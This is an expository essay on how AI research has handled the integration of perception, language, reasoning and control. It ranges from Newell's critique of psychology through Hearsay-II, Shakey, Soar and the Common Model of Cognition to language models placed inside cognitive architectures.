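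Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, such as people's tendency to remember the last items on a list best. He also listed 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or all at once. The questions reminded him of the parlour game Twenty Questions, in which each yes-or-no answer narrows the possibilities, but psychologists never seemed to settle theirs. For example, people who hear a different series of sounds in each ear find it easier to repeat one ear's series and then the other's than to repeat the sounds in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers on why, and a new article in *Science* had just offered another explanation. He was confident that it would not settle the matter either.

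His first reason was that people can do the same task by different methods, so an experiment on one step proves little unless the theory covers the whole method. Combining results from different methods can even produce a pattern that fits no individual. If ten people each learn something in a single jump, but on different attempts, their average score rises gradually. His second reason was that researchers carried only a rough verbal summary from each experiment to the next, so two results could conflict in their details without anyone noticing.

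Newell suggested three remedies: models complete enough to carry out the task they describe, many coordinated studies of one complex task such as chess, and a single program that could follow the instructions for many different experiments. He wanted small experiments to continue, and hoped the list of phenomena would double in ten years. As an example of using small experiments well, he cited a thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau modeled the whole process, then ran a separate small study to measure each quantity the model needed, such as the time a memory transfer takes. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), the single program occupied much of Newell's later career. He worked on Soar, a cognitive architecture, until his death in 1992.

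This paper supports the argument about machines less than its fame suggests, because Newell exempted AI from the complaint. He thought AI had "the ingredients of accumulation", since people kept producing programs that did everything their predecessors did and more. A program has to run, so people soon notice if a piece is missing. But that kind of progress requires each new program to include the abilities of the old ones. Once AI had split into subfields with their own tests, a better speech recogniser did not have to do anything a planning program did.

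### Abilities that constrain one another

Suppose the teacher in the geometry lesson says a word that could be "angels" or "angles". Based on the sound alone, a transcription program gives "angels" a probability of 0.55 and "angles" 0.45. A camera shows a board covered in triangles. Based on the scene alone, "angles" has a probability of 0.9 and "angels" 0.1.

Bayes' rule, which tells us how to update probabilities on new evidence, combines the two judgments. If the words were equally likely to begin with, and the sound and the scene are related only through the word, we multiply the probabilities for each word and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

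"angels": 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

"angles": 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405

probability of "angles" = 0.405 ÷ (0.405 + 0.055) ≈ 0.88

A pipeline whose transcriber had already written "angels" would probably be wrong, even though the transcriber worked correctly, because "angels" was the more likely word given the sound alone. In a thousand cases like this, the pipeline would be right about 120 times, while a system that combined the evidence would be right about 880 times.

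The scene matters much less when the sound is clear. If the sound favoured "angels" by 0.99 to 0.01, the same calculation would leave "angels" ahead at 0.92, even with triangles in the scene. Tests on clean recordings can therefore overstate how well a recogniser working alone would do in a noisy classroom.

Speech can also help vision. Once a system recognizes the word "angles", its vision program can use it as a cue to look for small arcs near the corners of the triangles. Without that cue, the program might label the picture "blackboard" and stop.

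In *Integrated A.I. systems*, the computer scientist Kristinn Thórisson (2007) attributes the breadth of animal and human abilities to a large set of very different, tightly integrated mechanisms, and argues that researchers will have to reproduce a good part of that set. He warns against assuming that the work can begin as soon as somebody finds the right glue, because joining mental faculties is more like gluing together between 100 and 100 million different materials, depending on how finely one divides the mind.

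### What an interface leaves out

Teams that build parts of a system separately have to agree early on an *interface*, which defines what each part will pass to the next. In the example above, the interface let the transcriber pass on only its best guess, so the 0.45 for "angles" was lost.

A better interface would have solved that problem. If the transcriber passes on both words with their probabilities, the next program can do the same multiplication and get 0.88. Separate parts can therefore avoid the error, but whoever designs the interface must know in advance what the later parts will need. A list of likely words leaves out the teacher's stress on "these" in "why are *these* angles equal?", and that stress may show that she has moved on to a different pair.

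No amount of cleverness later in the pipeline will bring such details back. Information theory has a result about this, the *data processing inequality*. If a program computes Y from X, and another program computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y carries about X. Here X is the recording, Y the transcript and Z the final answer. The answer cannot carry more information about the recording than the transcript did.

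Even a very detailed list of words may not be enough. The calculation assumed that the sound and the scene are related only through the word. But if the camera shows that the teacher is facing the board, her voice will be muffled, and the transcriber should interpret the sound differently from the start. The scene then has to affect the transcriber while it is still producing the list.

Newell had complained of a similar loss of detail when scientists passed one another short summaries of their experiments. Unlike the programs in a pipeline, though, scientists could still look up the details in the original paper.

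Parts can exchange so much information that they are hardly separate any more. Thórisson's rule for designing systems is to treat two components with a permanent one-to-one connection as a single component. By that rule, a transcriber and a vision program that constantly adjusted each other's work would be one part.

### Choosing what to work on

A system with several abilities also needs something to decide which of them to use, on what, and for how long. Newell illustrated this with the programming language Fortran. Fortran has basic operations, such as adding two numbers, and rules for which operation comes next, which he called the *control structure*. No one could tell what a program does from a list of the operations alone. He thought psychologists had described the mind's operations but left out its control structure, so for any task they could always invent another account of how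 people did it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the same difficulty with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. A second robot is built to work out the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore.

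AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. Dennett argues that better knowledge would not solve it. Even if the second robot knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on the wagon, it would still have to find that fact among all the others in time. In his words, "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless its design lets it find the right knowledge at the right moment.

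The third robot shows why adding a part is not an easy fix, because its relevance checker fails by examining everything. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made a similar point about programs that reason by logic. If a programmer adds rules about relevance, the program still draws all the useless conclusions, and also draws conclusions about how useless they are. Good control has to prevent most of the work from starting, and a separate controller could do that only if it already had a fair idea of what each of the other parts would find.

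Minsky and others tried giving programs stereotypes of common situations to indicate what to expect and what to ignore. Dennett thought that this worked while the world matched the stereotype, but that otherwise the programs blundered on like insects following a fixed routine. Decades later, in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, he defined intelligence as the ability to choose wisely among a large number of problem-solving methods. By that definition, a collection of excellent methods is not intelligent unless something chooses well among them.

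### Whole animals

If the trouble lies in how the parts work together, one solution is to start with a simple system that has all of them. The best-known slogan for this approach is the title of a commentary, *Why Not the Whole Iguana?* (Dennett, 1978). An iguana cannot play chess or prove theorems, but a single small brain coordinates its seeing, moving, feeding and avoiding predators.

Dennett was responding to an article by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn on how evidence should constrain computer models of the mind. The contents pages of *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1978) also list commentaries by Newell and Aaron Sloman.

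Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a research programme around whole animals. He contrasted "complete creatures" with "isolated cognitive simulators" in the title of a 1989 chapter. *the attentional spotlight*, a memoir by a former student, describes his plan to build insects first, then an iguana, then a cat and possibly, if the cat went well, a human. After modelling at least a bit of insect intelligence, he decided during a sabbatical in 1992 that he had only one more major effort left in him, and skipped ahead to humans. He chose to model a two-year-old to make the task easier.

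The result was a robot called Cog, which Dennett, a member of the team, describes in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (1994). Cog was the size of an adult and had two arms, no legs, a head that turned and eyes that could make about three jumps a second, compared with four or five for a person. The team planned for it to speak, use its vision to handle objects and learn through a long artificial infancy.

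Combining parts in the robot Cog created problems that none of them would have had alone. Its eyes were delicate video cameras and its arms were strong enough to break them, so the team had to build in a crude sense of pain to keep the robot from punching itself in the eye. Dennett also imagined a team that could not use ordinary motors because their noise would interfere with the robot's hearing, even though the motors and microphones each worked properly on their own.

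Parts can also produce useful results that no one built into them. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995), Dennett recalls the roboticist Maja Mataric showing a video of her robots moving together through a laboratory. "They're flocking," she said, "but that's not what they think they're doing." None of the robots needed a representation of a flock to flock.

Researchers who try to build whole systems must still decide what to leave out, just as the builder of a speech recogniser does, because no model includes everything. The Cog team left out legs and, at first, colour vision. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites an old joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. It also cites Pylyshyn's point that a model with no restrictions could be any computer program, while one with every possible restriction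 would be a whole human being. Whole-animal researchers preferred a crude version of the whole animal to an excellent version of one part, but it is not obvious that the crude version always teaches more.

### Integration as a subject in itself

By the mid-2000s, some researchers argued that integration needed research of its own and no longer treated it as the last step in building a system.

*How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (Sloman, 2006) gives several reasons why AI split into separate areas. Problems turned out to contain further deep problems, and keeping up with even one area was hard. Many newcomers came from other disciplines and had to learn AI quickly, so they read only what their supervisors read. When AI's bold predictions failed, researchers kept blaming the failures on having used the wrong tools or the wrong way of representing knowledge. Each new fashion then created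 another faction that knew little about the rest of the field.

Sloman doubted that work from these fragments could be combined into anything like a human mind. He proposed starting from a detailed description of something a future system should do and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. For the geometry lesson, an early step might be finding what the teacher is pointing at, and a later one answering a question about two marked angles. Some steps must come before others, and the rest can come in any order. The plan was attractive because people who disagree about methods can still agree that a result is worth achieving.

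Ronald Brachman had made integration the subject of his 2005 presidential address to AAAI, the main American society for AI research. In the published version he recommended "integrated systems thinking and grand challenges", and he was somewhat encouraged by a few large projects that were reuniting the field. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, wrote that the most important challenge in AI was getting components to interact in larger systems, including components built by quite different methods. Thórisson, more practically, wanted tools for building large architectures, a method for designing systems that respond in real time, and easier ways for laboratories to share code.

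Some years later he went further with two colleagues. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue that dividing up the features of a mind makes general intelligence harder to build. Researchers had studied learning from a single example, learning throughout life and carrying lessons from one task to another as separate topics. Wang and colleagues think these abilities would all appear together in a system that built its solutions step by step, according to its history and situation. They think a fixed procedure, which handles the same problem the same way every time, is the wrong starting point.

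This is an argument from principle. The paper contains no system that shows the features arriving together.

### The case for one part at a time

The defenders of separate work also had good arguments. Wang and colleagues quote a well-known AI textbook that welcomed the change in the field because researchers now built on existing theories and supported their claims with theorems or experiments instead of relying on intuition. Narrow tasks with clear scores also make failures easier to trace. When a robot with cameras, arms and speech fails to fetch a cup, it can take weeks to find which part caused the failure.

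Better components also make integrated systems possible. Suppose a task needs five steps in sequence and each succeeds 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole task succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 95% of the time. A team that tried to integrate the 90% components might conclude that its design was wrong when the components were not good enough. Components can correct some of each other's errors, as in the "angles" example, but not if they all provide poor evidence.

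Studying things by taking them apart has worked very well in other sciences, but Thórisson found this only partly reassuring. Arguably, the subjects people understood first were the simplest and best suited to their methods, and minds might not be simple or suited to those methods.

Separately built parts might also add up if the mind itself is a loose collection of devices. Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a 1978 debate in which the linguist Noam Chomsky conceded that people might understand conversation through hundreds or thousands of jerry-built devices. Chomsky thought this would be a shame because it would make psychology uninteresting. He wanted psychology to have a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all. Minsky replied that psychology could also be interesting if it turned out to be like engineering. Dennett sided with Minsky because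 natural selection works by tinkering. If it made a mind out of partly integrated gadgets, engineers might do the same, one gadget at a time.

Dennett's essay also bears on how much weight to give the pessimists, whose reasons were mostly arguments about what must go wrong. AI researchers, he writes, respond to such arguments by building the thing and seeing what happens. Some of these arguments are sound, but others rest only on what the people making them could not imagine.

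In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Miles Brundage points out that one system's skill with language and another's skill at perception do not imply that anyone can combine the two to do a job that needs both. Many jobs need both. Someone who delivers food, for example, also chats with the customer. To make the dispute measurable, Brundage proposed giving each pair of abilities an interaction, which is positive if having both makes a system better at each and negative if combining them makes it worse at either. Cog's arms and eyes would have a negative interaction until the team added a sense of pain, while sight and hearing in the geometry lesson would have a positive one. He did not estimate any of these values, but his scheme allows for parts that add up well, badly or not at all, depending on the pair.

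### What large networks changed

Since then, developers have trained large neural networks on many tasks at once, and the old expectations have fared differently.

The claim that abilities constrain one another held up well. Networks became better at recognising words, translating sentences and answering questions when they could use more of the surrounding context. But they learned the constraints in training, whereas many of the pessimists had assumed that people would have to write them down. Training a network to predict well reinforces any useful relationship it finds, including ones no engineer would have thought of. Thórisson's 100 million materials were a much smaller problem for a training process that adjusts billions of connections automatically than for people joining parts by hand.

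The worry about interfaces also proved justified. In speech recognition and translation, chains of separately designed programs largely gave way to single networks trained from input to output, which can keep whatever details turn out to matter. Sloman was right that the products of the separate fields would be hard to combine, and engineers mostly replaced them instead. Yet the separate fields contributed a great deal to the later systems, including data sets, tests and many of the training methods. Experiments on today's multimodal models are needed to determine whether they use sight and sound together or only pass text between them.

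Progress on control has been more mixed. Training teaches a network which parts of its input matter, and this has made the frame problem much less severe. A chatbot that reads about a battery and a bomb on the same wagon will normally warn that pulling the wagon out brings the bomb along, without first considering irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. But the chatbot has an advantage over Dennett's robots, because whoever wrote the question had already picked out the wagon, the battery and the bomb from everything else in the room. It has been harder to train models to know when to stop, what to check and when to ask for help, and developers often leave part of that work to the harness.

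Other expectations held up less well. Brooks's plan to work up from insect-level to human-level intelligence was not the route that led to broad abilities, since machines could discuss philosophy before any robot could move around in the wild as well as an iguana. Wang and colleagues underestimated what fixed procedures can do. A trained network performs the same kind of calculation every time, but its answer depends on everything in its input, so it can treat the same problem differently in different circumstances. Their requirement that a system never stop learning is harder to dismiss, because a network that its developers freeze after training does not meet it.

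Researchers have seen both the positive and the negative interactions that Brundage described. Training on one task often improves a network's performance on others, which may be one reason language models' scores on different tests rise together. But training on a new task can also damage skills the network already had, so developers commonly include examples of the old tasks in the new training.

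## How have cognitive architectures joined perception, language and reasoning?

Long before developers trained one network on many tasks, a few research teams built systems in which separate programs for hearing, seeing, planning and remembering worked together on one task. The teams had to specify by hand what each program passed to the others and what determined which program ran next.

### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

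From 1971 to 1976 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid several teams to build machines that could understand speech. A team at Carnegie Mellon University produced Hearsay-II, which answered spoken questions about a collection of AI paper abstracts. The system had to work out which papers the speaker wanted, so a transcript alone was not enough.

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a design centred on a *blackboard*, a shared store that every program could read and change. Its levels ran from short segments of sound through syllables, words and word sequences to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis, for instance that the speaker said "by" between 0.52 and 0.72 seconds into the recording, and had a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The blackboard could hold rival hypotheses about the same stretch of sound at the same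 time.

About a dozen specialist programs posted and revised these hypotheses. Each had a condition and an action. When new syllables appeared, one program proposed words that contained them. When a promising phrase appeared, another predicted every word that the grammar allowed before or after it. The programs never called one another. When a change on the blackboard met a program's condition, the system queued that program's action. A scheduler estimated how useful each queued action would be and ran the one it rated highest.

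Erman and colleagues trace how the system processes a 2.25-second spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Starting from the sound, the programs propose 90 words, of which only four are right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". Another program joins neighbouring words into two correct fragments, "are" at the start and "and Feldman" at the end, and two wrong ones, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin".

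The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", and comparison with the sound ruled out 277 of them. The best remaining candidate was "Reddy", the name of an AI researcher, with a rating of 85, while the correct word, "any", got only 65. A pipeline that worked from left to right and kept only its best guess would have gone wrong, just as the transcriber in the geometry lesson did with "angels". The Hearsay-II scheduler turned to the end of the sentence, where "Feigenbaum" fitted well before "and Feldman", and "by" fitted before that. When the system tried "any" in front of "by", it found that "any" was also the last word of "are any", so it joined the two halves into a complete sentence. It then spent a dozen more steps on rivals such as "Are Reddy cited by", found nothing better, and turned the sentence into an instruction to cut the current list of papers down to those by Feigenbaum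 and Feldman.

The team also tested an early version of the system with and without its scheduler. The error rate was 29% with the scheduler and 48% when every eligible program ran in turn, which also took more than twice as long. In a separate experiment, starting from the most credible fragments anywhere in the sentence gave an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% for working from left to right.

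But more exchange between programs sometimes made the system worse. Earlier versions let the programs that dealt with sounds and syllables act on one another's results immediately, as the higher-level programs did. This hurt performance because the ratings for sounds and syllables were too unreliable to steer the search. Even among proposed words, the correct one ranked between fourth and fifth on average against about 20 competitors. The team therefore ran the lowest levels in a fixed order and allowed free exchange only from word sequences upward.

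By the end of 1976 Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. On 23 sentences it had never processed before, all from one speaker, it produced the wrong database request for 9%, or about two. It got at least one word wrong in 19% of the sentences, so it sometimes produced the right request despite a word error, which the word error rate would have counted only as a failure.

Yet the best system in the DARPA programme was Harpy, from the same university. A computer first spent 13 hours combining Harpy's vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation rules into a single network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. To recognise speech, Harpy looked for the path that best matched the sound, with no specialist programs exchanging hypotheses. On the same test material as Hearsay-II, it had a 5% error rate and used about a third as much computing.

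Erman and colleagues thought Harpy won partly because it could keep unlikely candidates for longer, and partly because it had better rules for how words run together and had been tuned much more. They expected it to struggle with tasks that needed more complicated kinds of knowledge, because all its knowledge had to fit one rigid format. Speech recognition nevertheless developed in Harpy's direction. Both systems combined evidence about sound and grammar, so the comparison counts against the assumption that integration requires separate expert modules exchanging information, but not against integration itself.

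### Shakey

Hearsay-II worked only with sound and text. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute in California had already joined sight, planning and movement in Shakey, a wheeled robot they developed between 1966 and 1972. It carried a television camera, a range finder and bump detectors, and communicated by radio with a computer too large for the robot to carry.

An operator typed in a task for the robot Shakey, and a program translated it into a logical statement of the goal. A list of similar statements described Shakey's surroundings, such as which room each box was in and which doorways joined the rooms. A planning program named STRIPS then searched for a series of actions that would turn the current list into one that included the goal. For each action, it had a record of what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. Lower-level programs drove the wheels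 and used the camera to correct the robot's estimate of its position. A monitoring program checked whether each step had worked and could repeat a step or request a new plan.

In the best-known demonstration, the operator told Shakey to push a block off a platform that the robot could not climb. Without being given the steps, Shakey found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the block off.

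STRIPS also offered a practical way around the frame problem, which defeated Dennett's imaginary robots. The planner treated an action as changing only what its record listed, so it did not have to check whether moving a wagon would alter the colour of the walls. Its results were therefore only as reliable as the records. If the record for pulling out a wagon did not mention the objects on top of it, the planner would still list the bomb as being in the room.

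Shakey's vision had a similar weakness. The camera served the planner well because the rooms were well lit and contained large, plain shapes that each matched something on the list. A cat would have matched nothing on it. The robot's abilities worked together on one task, but only in a world its designers had already described.

### Soar

In the early 1980s, Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar, a cognitive architecture, or fixed design for a whole mind. They wanted a design that did not depend on the task, so programmers add the knowledge needed for each job. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar's current form.

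Soar's working memory holds what is currently relevant, including the system's perceptions, goals and partial results. Soar also has three long-term memories. Procedural memory contains if-then rules for doing things, semantic memory contains facts, and episodic memory stores snapshots of past situations. A spatial-visual system holds images and three-dimensional scenes that Soar can rotate, move or add to, so a robot can simulate a movement before making it.

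Soar works by choosing *operators*, which are single actions such as turning left, adding two numbers or looking up a fact. Each choice takes one decision cycle:

1. New information from the senses and the long-term memories arrives in working memory.
2. All the rules that match the situation act at once. Some draw simple conclusions, some propose operators, and some compare the proposals, for example by rejecting one or marking it as better than another.
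3. When no more rules have anything to add, a fixed procedure weighs these preferences and selects one operator.
4. Further rules carry out the operator.
5. Any commands go out to the motors or the memories, and the cycle begins again.

The cycle stalls when the system doesn't know enough. For example, a robot on its way to the kitchen may be in a corridor with two doors, with rules that propose both doors and no rule that favors either. In Soar, this is called an *impasse*. Other impasses arise when no rule proposes anything, or when the system has chosen an operator, such as "tidy the room", that no rule can carry out directly.

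When Soar reaches an impasse, it opens a *substate*, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. All of Soar's usual abilities are available there. The robot can imagine going through each door, search its memory for the last time it was in the kitchen, or consult a stored map. If it finds that the left door leads to the kitchen, it records a preference for that door, the main cycle can choose, and the substate disappears. If it still can't decide, it opens another substate beneath the first. The robot keeps sensing throughout, so if somebody locks the right-hand door in the meantime, Soar drops the proposal to use it and the impasse ends.

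Soar then learns through a process called *chunking*. It traces back through the reasoning in the substate to find which facts about the original situation the result depended on. Those facts become the "if" part of a new rule, and the result becomes the "then" part. The robot's new rule might be that if the goal is the kitchen and one door leads there, it should prefer that door. The rule leaves out the colour of the carpet because the reasoning didn't use it. Next time, the robot can choose the door without reaching an impasse.

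Laird's favourite illustration is a short spoken conversation with a Soar agent that James Boggs built. The speaker asks the agent to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw that person's sister. The agent parses the first sentence and places an image of the word in its visual system. It rotates the image, recognises "MOM", looks up the meaning, finds the mother's sister in semantic memory and searches episodic memory for the latest meeting with her. No single ability could answer the question, and each depends on what another has just produced. This is a clear case of the joint-use claim, which requires a system to be able to use its abilities together on one task.

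### An architecture and a box of modules

Hearsay-II and Soar both have a shared store, rules or programs that respond to certain patterns in it, and a way of choosing what happens next. Pat Langley explained why they are still different kinds of design in *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems* (2006).

He describes a range of three designs. At one end, separate modules send messages directly to one another. The architecture specifies each module's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings, so a team can swap one vision program for another. In the middle, modules communicate through a blackboard, a shared store that they read from and write to, and they remain interchangeable. At the other end is a cognitive architecture in Newell's sense, which specifies particular memories, the form knowledge takes in them, and the processes that use and change that knowledge.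 An early choice about memory then limits what the designers can later decide about learning or planning. Newell wanted this mutual constraint because he was after a theory of the mind, not just a convenient way to assemble software.

In Icarus, Langley's own architecture, every belief or goal in short-term memory has to be an instance of a concept in long-term memory. For example, an Icarus agent that delivers packages in a simulated city cannot have the goal of driving on the correct side of the road unless it already has the concept of being on that side. Researchers could not replace the goal module with one from another laboratory without changing the memories as well.

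Tight commitments help a system's parts use one another's results by putting everything in a common form, but they also make a wrong decision harder to correct. If concepts turn out to need fuzzy boundaries, for example, the builder of a cognitive architecture may have to rethink the whole system, rather than replace one part as in a modular system.

### The standard model of the mind

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere published *A Standard Model of the Mind*, which set out what the architectures Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common. John Anderson and Lebiere developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon, mainly to model how people think and which parts of the brain they use. Sigma is Rosenbloom's more recent architecture. Researchers now usually call the shared model the Common Model of Cognition.

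*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) summarises the model of the mind that cognitive architecture research has produced. In this model, a working memory connects modules for perception, movement, long-term factual memory and long-term procedural memory. Perception, movement and factual memory can each use only their own section of working memory, known as a *buffer*. Procedural memory can access all the buffers, and its rules control the system by changing what they contain. The modules run in parallel, but the system chooses only one action per cycle, which lasts about 50 milliseconds in people. Complicated behaviour comes from many small choices in a row, with no separate module for planning.

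If a person says "Bring me the red cup" to a household robot built this way, the hearing module turns the sound into words and puts them in the module's own buffer. Rules that match those words place a cue in the buffer of factual memory, which returns the meaning of "cup", a small open container that people drink from. Over several cycles, other rules combine the pieces into the goal that the speaker should have an object that is both red and a cup.

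The robot hasn't yet located the cup, so another rule applies and places a request for red objects in the visual buffer. The vision module returns the shapes and positions of two objects, a bowl and a mug. A rule compares the shapes with the retrieved meaning of "cup" and rejects the bowl. If nothing red had been in view, a different rule could have retrieved the cup's usual location from factual memory.

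Next a rule puts a command in the motor buffer, and the robot starts to roll toward the table. Vision keeps updating the cup's position and the system makes a new choice every cycle, so the robot changes course if somebody slides the cup along the table. Each cycle takes 50 milliseconds, so a robot that needed 12 cycles to understand the sentence and eight to find the cup would begin to move about one second after the speaker finished.

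This design falls between a pipeline and a fully connected system. Unlike in a pipeline, messages travel in every direction many times a second, but the vision module cannot change how the hearing module processes sound. As with "angels" and "angles", the scene can help identify a mumbled word only if the hearing module posts the alternatives along with its best guess. The architecture permits this, since its symbols can carry numbers, but does not ensure it.

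Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, object that the model has a glaring omission and question the standard of evidence behind the supposed convergence of the three architectures. The second worry is reasonable, because Rosenbloom helped to create both Soar and Sigma, and all three designs descend from the tradition of rule-based models that Newell did much to establish. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed designs would be.

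Supporters can point to evidence from outside the tradition. Andrea Stocco and colleagues reported in 2021 that data on the human connectome, the network of connections in the brain, support the model, according to the title of their paper in the Soar group's *Publications* list. The organisers of a symposium on the model write on USC's *2017 Symposium* page that they expected it to be incomplete. Omissions often mean that researchers haven't yet agreed about something, not that they think it unimportant.

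*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) concedes that AI research without a unifying framework can look like five blind men describing an elephant. But it warns that adopting an exact model too early could push promising approaches aside. It also finds the comparison with physics weak. Physicists have symmetry laws that let them make predictions with their model, and they agree on what counts as a particle, while researchers who study the mind have no such laws and no agreed level of detail for listing its parts.

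### Scoring the architectures

DARPA commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, to assess how close such systems were to human abilities. In *Integrated Cognition*, Rolfe and Haugh (2004) assumed that a machine with human-level thought needs many distinct components, perhaps hundreds.

Their framework looks like a wheel with six spokes:

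| Dimension | An easier capability | A harder capability |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of mind | instinct | self-consciousness |
| Unification of behaviour | reacting | creativity |
| Ways of learning | rote learning | exploration and discovery |
| Subjects of reasoning | time | common sense |
| Methods of reasoning | deduction | analogy |
| Forms of knowledge | simple facts | stories and lessons |

The spokes contain 38 capabilities. In a short later summary, *Framework for Assessing AI Systems' Cognitive Architectures*, Rolfe and Haugh (2018) explain how they assessed 15 architectures against the list. A capability could be part of the core design, demonstrated by researchers with an extension, or something that further investment might add. A system would need all 38 to have fully human-level cognition.

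The result is an early cognitive profile, which shows a system's abilities side by side without adding them up. It is also a very soft measurement, because Rolfe and Haugh made the assessments together with the systems' designers and marked only whether a capability existed, not how well it worked. The spokes include reasoning about space and learning from conversation, but sight and hearing are not among the six dimensions. Perception appears only in the framework's example architecture, as one of the boxes through which information enters. So experts listing the ingredients of integrated cognition did not treat sight and hearing, which the modality claim requires of a mind, as measures of progress.

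Laird has assessed Soar against his own list of 15 capabilities, giving it eight "yes" marks, five "partial" and two "no". The two "no" marks are for a sense of self and a basic stock of common sense. He cautions that an architecture may get a "yes" because some agent once showed a capability on a few tasks, which does not mean that it would work across all the tasks a general system would meet. A harsher judge, he writes, would rate many of the capabilities "partial" at most.

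### What they achieved, and the objections

Researchers have used the cognitive architecture Soar to control more than 20 kinds of real robot, as well as characters in games and large military-style simulations. Some Soar agents have run for 30 days without interruption, and Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items while it still reacted fast enough for real-time use. A Soar agent named Rosie learns new tasks, including games and household procedures, from a person who explains them in English while it works. In the 2010s, an instructor could already correct Rosie in the middle of a task and it would keep what it learned, which many later chatbots could not do.

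But Rosie understands only restricted English, and it could not have learned its tasks without the rules and facts that people had already written for it. The most familiar complaint about these architectures is that they provide the mechanisms for thinking but depend on people to supply the knowledge. Their defenders reply that chunking writes new rules automatically, that an agent can load existing databases of words and facts, and that people aren't born without knowledge either. The reply is fair about learning, but it does not explain where common sense would come from. Laird admits he is unsure whether Soar merely lacks that knowledge or could not represent and use it properly.

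Cognitive architectures have also been criticised for their limited perception. Langley acknowledges that Soar and ACT began with central thinking and were linked to the outside world later. Icarus put more weight on perception and action from the start, but its driving agent still receives a list of values, such as its own speed as 24.0 and each lane line's length, colour and angle, so the architecture doesn't have to find the lane lines in an image. Hearsay-II, despite its faults, started from microphone input. According to Goertzel, later versions of Soar use neural networks for perception and action around a symbolic core. This improves perception and action, but the core still relies on the labels it receives, so if the network labels a mug as a bowl, the rules will look for another cup.

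It is also hard to tell whether one architecture is better than another, because architectures have rarely taken the same test. Hearsay-II and Harpy did, and their builders learned a great deal from it. Hearsay-II did not beat Harpy, but designers can answer that a general system should not have to beat specialized systems at their own task, and that Newell wanted researchers to judge whole systems by their range. Judging range fairly still requires a broad set of tasks that many systems attempt. Language models have had one for years. Ilić and Gignac could compare hundreds of them because every model accepted the same written questions, whereas an ACT-R model of mental arithmetic and a Soar robot have hardly any task in common.

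These systems also bear on the argument that intelligence needs many abilities working together, because joining abilities did not make them broad. Boggs's agent meets the one-system claim and the joint-use claim, and it even has a visual system of sorts, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Language models began with enormous breadth but very little of the memory, goals and control that architects had spent decades on. The architects were slow to recognise this breadth. Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) still described even programs that produced fluent text as specialised systems for narrowly defined tasks. That description was doubtful then, and it is clearly wrong for the general models that now write software and help to prove theorems.

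Goertzel was more careful the following year. He called language models "closed-scope" systems, which can do a very wide range of tasks, but only of the kinds that appear on the internet. He traced many of their weaknesses, such as poor multi-step reasoning and a lack of self-direction, to pieces missing from their cognitive architecture, and argued that gradual improvement would not get them to human-level general intelligence with any realistic amount of computing. Since then, training has improved their reasoning far more than he seems to have expected. But developers have also added some of the pieces he had in mind, by building memory, tools and a working loop into the software around the model.

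### Language models inside architectures

Combining cognitive architectures with language models was an obvious step, because the architectures were strong in control and weak in knowledge, while language models were the reverse. The Soar group's list of publications shows how quickly this became a research area. A first paper on prompting language models to help a Soar agent learn tasks appeared in 2022. A symposium on joining architectures with generative models followed in 2023, and by 2025 there were several projects.

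Some of this work addresses the need to write rules by hand. In 2025 Yuan and colleagues presented NL2GenSym, which uses language models to turn ordinary language into rules for Soar. Ganeriwala and colleagues evaluated the use of language models to translate between ACT-R and Soar models, which is tedious to do by hand and requires knowing both systems. Laird, with Robert Wray and James Kirk, has used language models to write a formal specification of a problem, which a cognitive system can then solve. Other work goes in the opposite direction. A 2025 paper by Wray, Kirk and Laird applies design patterns from cognitive architectures to agents that run on a general language model, without using the architectures' software.

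Goertzel's distinction helps here because a language model can have two different roles in a combined system. In most of today's agents, the model interprets the situation, chooses the next step and calls on a calculator or search engine when necessary, while the harness carries out its requests. In a Soar agent, the fixed decision procedure chooses the next step, and the model is one more source of knowledge, like semantic memory. An impasse is the natural time to consult the model. For example, the robot in the corridor could ask it where kitchens usually are, check the answer against its map and record a preference.

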